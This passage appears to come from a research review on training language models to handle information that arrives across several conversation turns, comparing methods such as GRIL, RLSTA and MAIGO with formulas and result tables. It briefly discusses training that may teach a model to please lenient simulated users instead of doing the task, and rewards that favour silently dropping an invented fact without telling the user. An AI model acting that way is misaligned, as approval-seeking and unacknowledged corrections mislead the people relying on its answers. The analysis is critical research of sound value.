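The average improvement of 75 per cent that Wang and colleagues report for ICPO is over the untrained models, not over ordinary reinforcement learning as they state. Over ordinary reinforcement learning, the gains are 26 and 17 per cent. They also argue that ordinary reinforcement learning makes models overconfident and worse in conversation. It did make the models answer too early more often, but their scores still rose, probably because they got better at maths. Models trained with ICPO scored about the same on complete maths problems as those given ordinary training, so ICPO didn't make them refuse ordinary problems.

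The reward that comes closest to the rule at the start of this section is in Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*. Their method, GRIL, removes a sentence containing a number from half of its maths problems. When the model replies that the information is insufficient, a program supplies the missing sentence. The reward on an incomplete problem is

$$0.3 \times 0.5^{\,n} + 0.7 \times [\text{final answer correct}],$$

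where $n$ is the number of turns before the model asks, and the bracket is 1 or 0. (This takes the basic rewards for asking and for a right answer as 1 each.) A model that asks at once and then solves the problem earns 1, and one that first makes a wrong attempt earns 0.85. On complete problems, a needless request costs 2.

The table shows how many incomplete problems the models eventually solved.

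| Model | Untrained | Told that facts might be missing | Fine-tuned on examples | GRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.8% | 21.0% | 31.6% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 20.6% | 54.9% | 62.7% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 16.0% | 44.6% | 48.4% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 41.3% | 66.7% | 63.6% | 72.8% |

A simple instruction achieved much of the gain in three of the four models. Training had the further advantage of producing few needless requests. On a test with equal numbers of complete and incomplete problems, the precision and recall that Qiu and colleagues report imply that the trained 1.5B model asked for more information on about 3.5 per cent of complete problems.

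The large penalty may not suit ordinary conversation. Asking first instead of after a failed attempt gains only 0.15 if a fact is missing, but loses 2 if nothing is. A model that could rely on recovering later should therefore ask first only when at least 93 per cent sure that something is missing, compared with 8 per cent in the example with four dependent turns. The high threshold hardly matters in these maths problems, where a missing number usually leaves an obvious gap. It matters more for the Lisbon message, where "600 euros" leaves no gap.

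### Avoiding an error or fixing one

Avoiding a wrong guess and recovering from one are different skills, and only some of these rewards cover both.

| Method | Who plays the user in training | Does fixing an earlier error earn a reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A model that knows the wanted answer | No, the dialogue ends after one question and answer |
| Wu and colleagues (CollabLLM) | GPT-4o mini with a goal | Yes, if it improves the simulated outcome |
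| Li and colleagues (RLAAR) | A script that sends the next shard | Yes, through the final answer |
| Wang and colleagues (ICPO) | Nobody, since training uses single replies | No |
| Qiu and colleagues (GRIL) | A program that supplies the missing fact | Yes, after the program rejects an attempt |

A reward for fixing errors doesn't guarantee that a model learns to fix them. As training teaches a model to guess less, its dialogues contain fewer wrong guesses, so it gets less practice at recovering from them. RLAAR's results don't separate learning to hold back from learning to recover. Training on final answers alone improved Qwen3 1.7B's sharded score while the model became worse at abstaining, so it must have learned something other than holding back. It may have learned to recover from wrong guesses, or just to combine facts from several messages.

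GRIL came closer to measuring recovery. It gave models the missing fact whether or not they had asked for it. When Qwen2.5 1.5B had wrongly tried to solve an incomplete problem, it recovered in 36.9 per cent of cases before training and 48.2 per cent afterwards, a gain of 11.3 points. But its score on complete problems from the same source rose by 17.7 points, so better maths could account for the improvement in recovery.

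In all of these recoveries, the program had reported an error to the model, but nobody pointed out the error in the Lisbon conversation. To practise repair without such a report, a model would need dialogues in which it has already made a plausible wrong guess, the user carries on as if nothing had happened, and the reward depends on whether the model raises the problem itself. Training on planted errors would provide this. Methods such as MAIGO instead train the model to match its own single-prompt answers.

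### Simulated users and real ones

Most of these methods depend on a simulated user who answers every question helpfully. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated customers with real ones. A simulated customer may give a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a real one might write, "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". Real customers also get angry more often. A model trained with simulated customers may learn that one question is enough to get everything it needs.

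*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that some simulated users go along with the model's errors, so training can teach the model to win their approval instead of doing the task. This is a particular danger for repair, because a simulated user who accepts a wrong plan gives the model no reason to fix it.

GRIL also tested two less helpful kinds of user. Training raised the 1.5B model's success rate from 12.8 to 47.2 per cent when the missing fact came mixed with irrelevant chat, and from 62.5 to 86.7 per cent when the user answered "I don't know". GRIL acknowledges that the simulated user in training is still ideal, because it always knows whether a fact is missing and which one.

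In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of simulated user in training affects how well an assistant does with real people. They trained copies of Qwen2.5 3B, a small model, with the same rewards but different simulated users. One simulated user was a language model told to act like a user, and another was the same language model after fine-tuning on real users' messages from WildChat. In a trial with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model did no better than the untrained assistant, winning 51 per cent of comparisons, while the one trained with the fine-tuned model won 58 per cent. The rewards covered the general quality of a conversation, so the trial doesn't show whether either assistant had learned to repair misunderstandings.

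CollabLLM used the first kind of simulated user, yet it did well with real people. In a trial, 201 people wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants. Compared with the untrained model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut time by 10.4 per cent. People took longest with the third assistant, which had instructions to ask questions but no extra training. One participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". CollabLLM had a milder version of the same fault and made one person repeat information.

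The results may differ because of the tasks. Wu and colleagues trained their model on document editing, which is close to what the participants did, while Suh and colleagues trained theirs on a wide range of chats. CollabLLM's trial also relied on participants' ratings of their own documents, which had no checkable requirements. The trial is therefore good evidence that people liked the questions but weak evidence that the questions prevented errors.

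## Training a model to match its own single-prompt answers

A model that fails a task spread over several turns can often solve it when given the whole task in a single prompt. Its single-prompt answers can therefore serve as targets for training it on conversations, without a stronger model as a teacher. Such a teacher would be hard to find, since even the strongest models that Laban and colleagues tested got lost in sharded conversations.

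A stronger teacher may not help much. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B in the usual way to imitate a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the smaller model's score on sharded maths problems fell from 39.2 to 30.7 per cent. When they trained it to match its own single-prompt answers instead, its score rose to 60.4 per cent.

Training of this kind can only bring out an ability that the model already has. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for that ability by letting models try each conversation eight times. When the details came one at a time, the success rate of a single attempt fell by more than 20 per cent on average, while the share of tasks that models solved at least once in eight attempts fell by less than 7 per cent. As with Laban and colleagues' measure of aptitude, a general decline could produce this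 pattern. But the result shows that models still answer correctly often enough for training to reinforce those answers.

### A reward for answers that fit the whole request

Chen, Zhang and colleagues call their method RLSTA, for "reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors". They built two kinds of dialogue from school maths problems. In one, the user adds details one at a time, and in the other, the user states the whole problem with some wrong values and then corrects them. They kept only dialogues where the model was right more often when given the complete, correct request in a single prompt than in the dialogue.

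The model then writes eight different final replies to each dialogue, and each reply earns the reward

$$R = V + \tfrac{1}{8}\,S, \qquad S = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)^{1/n}.$$

$V$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. $S$ measures how natural the reply is for the original model $p_0$ given only the complete request $x$. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities $p_0$ assigns to the reply's $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$.

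In one test, a user asks for the total cost of John's physical therapy. John has two-hour sessions twice a week for six weeks, at $125 an hour, so the answer is $3,000. Before the user gives the price, the model invents an insurance policy that covers 80 per cent of the cost. The untrained model keeps the policy in its last reply and answers $600, while the trained model answers $3,000. The reward encourages leaving the policy out because $p_0$, conditioned on a request that never mentions insurance, gives a low probability to a sentence about it.

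The table compares RLSTA with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers. The figures are percentages of maths problems solved.

| Model | Details added: untrained | Ordinary RL | RLSTA | Values corrected: untrained | Ordinary RL | RLSTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.3 | 63.6 | 71.5 | 60.3 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.8 | 80.3 | 85.7 | 66.9 | 83.6 | 82.2 |
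| Qwen3 4B | 77.2 | 83.9 | 90.3 | 81.4 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.0 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 58.5 | 62.0 | 64.0 |

When the user added details, RLSTA scored 4 to 8 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning. When the user corrected values, it scored at most 2 points higher, and with Qwen2.5 7B it scored 1.4 points lower. The dialogues with corrections are closer to conversational repair, and most of the improvement in them came from ordinary reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers.

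RLSTA performed about as well when the researchers removed $V$ and rewarded only $S$, so it could be useful where nobody can check the answers. But they had still used the right answers to choose the training dialogues. Without that selection, rewarding $S$ alone did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on the same dialogues.

The gains also carried over to a reasoning mode not used in training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained another version of Qwen3 4B with reasoning switched off. When tested with reasoning switched on, it scored 92.0 per cent on problems with added details, up from 78.8 per cent before training.

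### Learning to wait before answering

RLSTA trains only the last reply, so it doesn't directly discourage early guesses. *Found in Conversation* addresses those guesses in its first stage, which fine-tunes the model on dialogues where the assistant waits until it has every detail. Early in these dialogues, the assistant says only that something is missing. Later it may ask for a specific fact, but only if another model has confirmed that the task requires it and the user hasn't given it yet. The last reply is usually a correct answer that the model being trained gave when it received all the shards as a list.

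Afterwards, the model tends to wait too long, sometimes even when it has everything it needs. The second stage therefore trains the final answer with a student and a teacher copy of the model, as Intent-OPSD does. The student reads the sharded conversation, including its own earlier replies, and the teacher reads the list. Both copies then go through an answer that the teacher wrote and give their probabilities for each next token. The loss is again the average difference between these probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

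$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t \in Y} \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p^T_t \,\|\, m_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p^S_t \,\|\, m_t)\right], \qquad m_t = \tfrac{1}{2}(p^T_t + p^S_t).$$

Here $Y$ is the set of token positions in the answer, and $p^T_t$ and $p^S_t$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at position $t$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another.

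Suppose only two tokens are plausible at some point in the answer. The teacher assigns them probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, and the student assigns them 10 and 90. That position adds about 0.37 to the sum, or about 0.06 if training moves the student to 60 and 40 per cent. The student gets this feedback on every token, whereas a reward for the right answer gives it one number for the whole reply.

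The table shows the results on maths. The last column divides the trained model's sharded score by the untrained model's score on the list.

| Model | List, untrained | Shards, untrained | Shards, trained | Share of list score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 93% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 94% |
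| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 92% |

These shares slightly overstate how well the method works, because the sharded score counts a model's best attempt. Training also made the smallest model worse at single prompts. Its score on the list fell from 60.2 to 52.6, while the larger models' scores changed much less.

Fine-tuning alone raised Llama 3.1 8B's sharded score from 44.7 to 55.6 per cent. Adding the second stage raised it to 60.0 per cent when the earlier replies in the training conversations came from a fixed collection, and to 71.7 per cent when the student wrote them itself. So the model benefits from practising on the kind of transcript it produces.

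The trained models rarely waited too long. After receiving every detail, they failed to attempt an answer in 0.9 to 3.3 per cent of conversations, compared with 5.0 to 22.2 per cent before training. Telling a model to wait without training it was much less reliable. A rule in the system prompt against guessing missing values raised the scores of OLMo and Phi-4 by about 7 points but lowered those of the other three models by 5 to 13 points.

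What the models had learned also carried over to other tasks, but only after more fine-tuning. With 96 to 201 examples of final answers, Llama 3.1 8B's score on sharded database queries rose from 31.4 to 62.0 per cent, close to its 65.4 on the list. On calls to software tools, Phi-4 rose from 29.9 to 89.0 per cent, well above its original 67.3 on the list. Part of that gain came from learning the test's strict format, which Phi-4 had often failed to follow even in single prompts.

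In one test, a simulated user first gave wrong values, such as a price of $250 for a pair of shoes, and later corrected them. The trained Llama 3.1 8B solved 69.5 per cent of these problems, compared with 71.0 per cent of the same problems without wrong values. This result is encouraging, but the test had only 20 problems. A model that waits to answer also has an advantage here, because it has calculated little or nothing from the wrong values when the correction arrives.

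### Training the replies in the middle

*Found in Conversation* trains the model only on fixed examples for the replies before the last one. MAIGO also gives the model token-by-token feedback on these replies. Zheng and colleagues' training method builds on their finding that deleting a model's earlier replies often improved its last one.

The reference, which plays the part of the teacher, is a slowly updated average of the student's own weights. The student writes a reply, and the loss compares the probabilities that student and reference give to each token of it. Let $D(A, B)$ be the average difference when the student has read $A$ and the reference has read $B$. With $u_i$ for the user's messages, $r_i$ for the model's replies, $T$ for the number of user messages and $x$ for the complete task, the three losses are

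$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mid}} = w_t\, D\big((u_1, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}, u_t),\; (u_1, \dots, u_t)\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} = D\big((u_1, r_1, \dots, r_{T-1}, u_T),\; (u_1, \dots, u_T, x)\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = D(x, x).$$

For a middle reply, the reference reads the user's messages so far but none of the model's earlier replies. It doesn't read the complete task, because that would make it favour replies that use facts the user has not yet given. For the final answer, it reads all the user's messages and a restatement of the complete task. The third loss applies in one in five training steps. In those steps, both copies read the single prompt, and the slow-moving reference keeps the student from getting worse at single prompts.

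The weight $w_t$ reduces the effect of middle replies that the reference finds very unlikely:

$$w_t = \frac{\tilde{\delta}_t}{\tilde{\delta}_t + \delta_t}.$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the average gap between the two copies' log probabilities for the reply's tokens, and $\tilde{\delta}_t$ is the median gap in the conversation so far. A reply with a typical gap gets a weight of one half, and one with three times that gap gets a quarter. Replies that have strayed furthest from the clean history therefore count least, even though they probably need the most correction. Zheng and colleagues weight them this way because they consider the reference's feedback on them less reliable.

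The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B on sharded tasks, with the untrained model's single-prompt scores for comparison.

| Training | Maths | Tool calls | Database queries | Python code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 17.8 | 42.2 | 80.6 | 52.8 |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 72.1 | 18.2 | 44.1 | 77.7 | 53.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 73.2 | 21.5 | 42.5 | 83.5 | 55.2 |
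| RLSTA | 77.0 | 24.5 | 45.0 | 84.0 | 57.6 |
| MAIGO | 82.5 | 46.8 | 50.0 | 85.2 | 66.1 |
| Single prompt, untrained | 89.1 | 82.2 | 61.2 | 84.8 | 79.3 |

More than half of MAIGO's gain came from the tool-call task. On the other three tasks, it gained about 8 points on average. Its single-prompt average fell slightly, from 79.3 to 78.6.

The comparison may understate what RLSTA can do. In its own paper, RLSTA raised the same model's score on maths with added details by 21.9 points, but in this comparison it raised it by only 6.5. Ordinary reinforcement learning also produced a much smaller gain here, 2.7 points instead of 16.5. The two studies used different training data and simulated users, so they don't settle which method is better.

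Zheng and colleagues also removed parts of MAIGO one at a time:

| Version | Average sharded score |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 66.1 |
| Final answer compared with the single prompt alone | 65.9 |
| No single-prompt loss | 63.8 |
| Equal weights for middle replies | 62.8 |
| No loss on middle replies | 61.6 |

The loss on middle replies mattered most, but training without it still produced two thirds of the gain over the untrained model. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning to give a good final answer despite what was already in the transcript.

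### Guessing less, or relying less on old guesses

A model can improve on sharded tasks by guessing less or by relying less on its old guesses. *Found in Conversation* trains a model to do both, while MAIGO's example transcripts mainly show a model that still guesses early but is better at dropping those guesses later. In the conversation about a company's net profit margin, where the untrained model kept declining to answer, the trained model makes up a total revenue of $500,000 and calls the function. When the user gives the real figure of $100,000, the model calls the function again with that. It then invents figures for the company's debts and assets, and replaces them when the user gives the real ones. Its last reply is correct, but a real product might already have carried out the earlier calls.

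In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether training makes a model rely less on an old answer. Their method, CCOPD, trains the model only on its final answer, by comparing its probabilities with those of a frozen copy that reads the single prompt. They gave Qwen3 8B complete maths problems and added either a wrong solution in an earlier assistant reply or a wrong hint from the user.

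| What the model read | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| The problem and a wrong solution from the assistant | 33.0% | 89.3% |
| The problem and a wrong hint from the user | 63.1% | 88.3% |

This is the clearest evidence that the training reduces carry-over, because the problem was complete and only the misleading text varied. It also made the model less likely to accept a user's wrong answer. But every planted answer was wrong, so a model that ignored all earlier text would have done just as well.

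Two results suggest that these models still use the earlier conversation. In a narrow test where the task required information from an earlier reply, the CCOPD model scored 82.5 per cent, the same as on the original tasks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each final reply with the one before it. After RLSTA training, the two replies were still very similar where the earlier conversation had led the untrained model to a right answer, but less similar where it had led to a wrong one.

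### A right answer is not yet a repair

A model that only waits or ignores an old mistake doesn't tell the user that an earlier reply was wrong. In the therapy example, the parts of the trained model's reply that the paper prints give the right total but don't mention the insurance it had invented. A user who had already noted that insurance would cover most of the bill might not realise this was false.

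The tests give a model no credit for explaining why it changed an answer. In MAIGO's tool-call tasks, the instructions forbid any text besides the calls, so a model that wrote "I used the wrong revenue before" would break the rules. In one maths transcript, the trained model answers 5 and then, after it receives another fact, 12. The paper prints only these numbers, so we can't tell whether the model explained the change.

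The training may even discourage acknowledgements of earlier mistakes. A copy of the model that has read only the complete request has seen no earlier mistake, so it gives a low probability to a sentence such as "My earlier total was wrong." Suppose a reply has 100 tokens and the original model gives each a probability of 0.9. RLSTA's $S$ is then 0.9. If the reply instead opens with an acknowledgement and the original model gives its first three tokens a probability of 0.001 each, $S$ falls to about 0.73. The total reward falls by only 0.02, compared with the 1 point for a right answer. But when all eight replies are right, only $S$ separates them, and training favours the ones that don't mention the mistake. This follows from the formula, but researchers would have to count acknowledgements before and after training to measure the effect.

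Comparing with a single prompt also can't resolve an ambiguity that the single prompt shares. If we merged all the Lisbon user's messages into one, it would still contain "600 euros", and the teacher would probably make the same wrong guess as the student. If the user had written "No, 600 each", the merged request would contain the right budget, and the student could learn to plan for 1,800 euros. But it would not learn to add that the table from the previous turn was out of date. To teach that, the teacher would need the old table as well as the corrected request, and training would have to reward a reply that mentions the difference.

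### Larger models and open-ended talk

Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The largest model was Gemma 4 26B, which uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters at a time. Chen and colleagues trained it with Intent-OPSD, and its average score on uninterrupted sharded tasks, calculated from their figures for each task, rose from 57 to 76 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 73 per cent, and the untrained model scored 95 per cent with single prompts. The basic idea still works at that size, but nobody has published such a test on a model close to the most capable ones of late 2026. Those models may have less to gain, and their developers may already use similar training.

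Almost all the strong results come from tasks with a definite right answer. Training Qwen3 8B with CCOPD on maths alone raised its average on sharded code, tool calls and database queries from 48.8 to 68.0, but its average on table captions and summaries rose only from 19.4 to 22.9. RLSTA improved three of four models on sharded summaries but barely changed the fourth, Qwen2.5 7B. Zheng and colleagues left out summaries and captions so that a program could check every answer.

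The closest test on open-ended conversation involves role-play. *OSPD* (2026) describes a self-distillation method that trains a model to stay in character over long dialogues. Between 10 and 60 turns, the model's consistency score fell from 88.2 to 83.0, compared with a fall from 82.0 to 60.0 for an ordinarily fine-tuned model and from 86.0 to 74.0 for one trained with reinforcement learning over several turns. The paper attributes the smaller decline to practice on 40-turn dialogues, which teaches the model to recover from small lapses. This suggests that self-distillation can limit decline even when there is no right answer to check against. But a model could stay in character and still fail to notice a misunderstanding, such as the wrong budget for a holiday it is planning.

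Unlike sharded tasks, ordinary conversations also often have no equivalent single prompt. If the Lisbon user writes "Swap the second museum for something outdoors", the request makes sense only alongside the model's list of museums. Such messages were common in the real chats that Huang and colleagues studied. Building a single prompt from such a conversation would require deciding which parts of the model's replies the user had accepted and which were mistakes. Repair requires the same judgement, and a model that got it wrong would pass its misreading on to the student.
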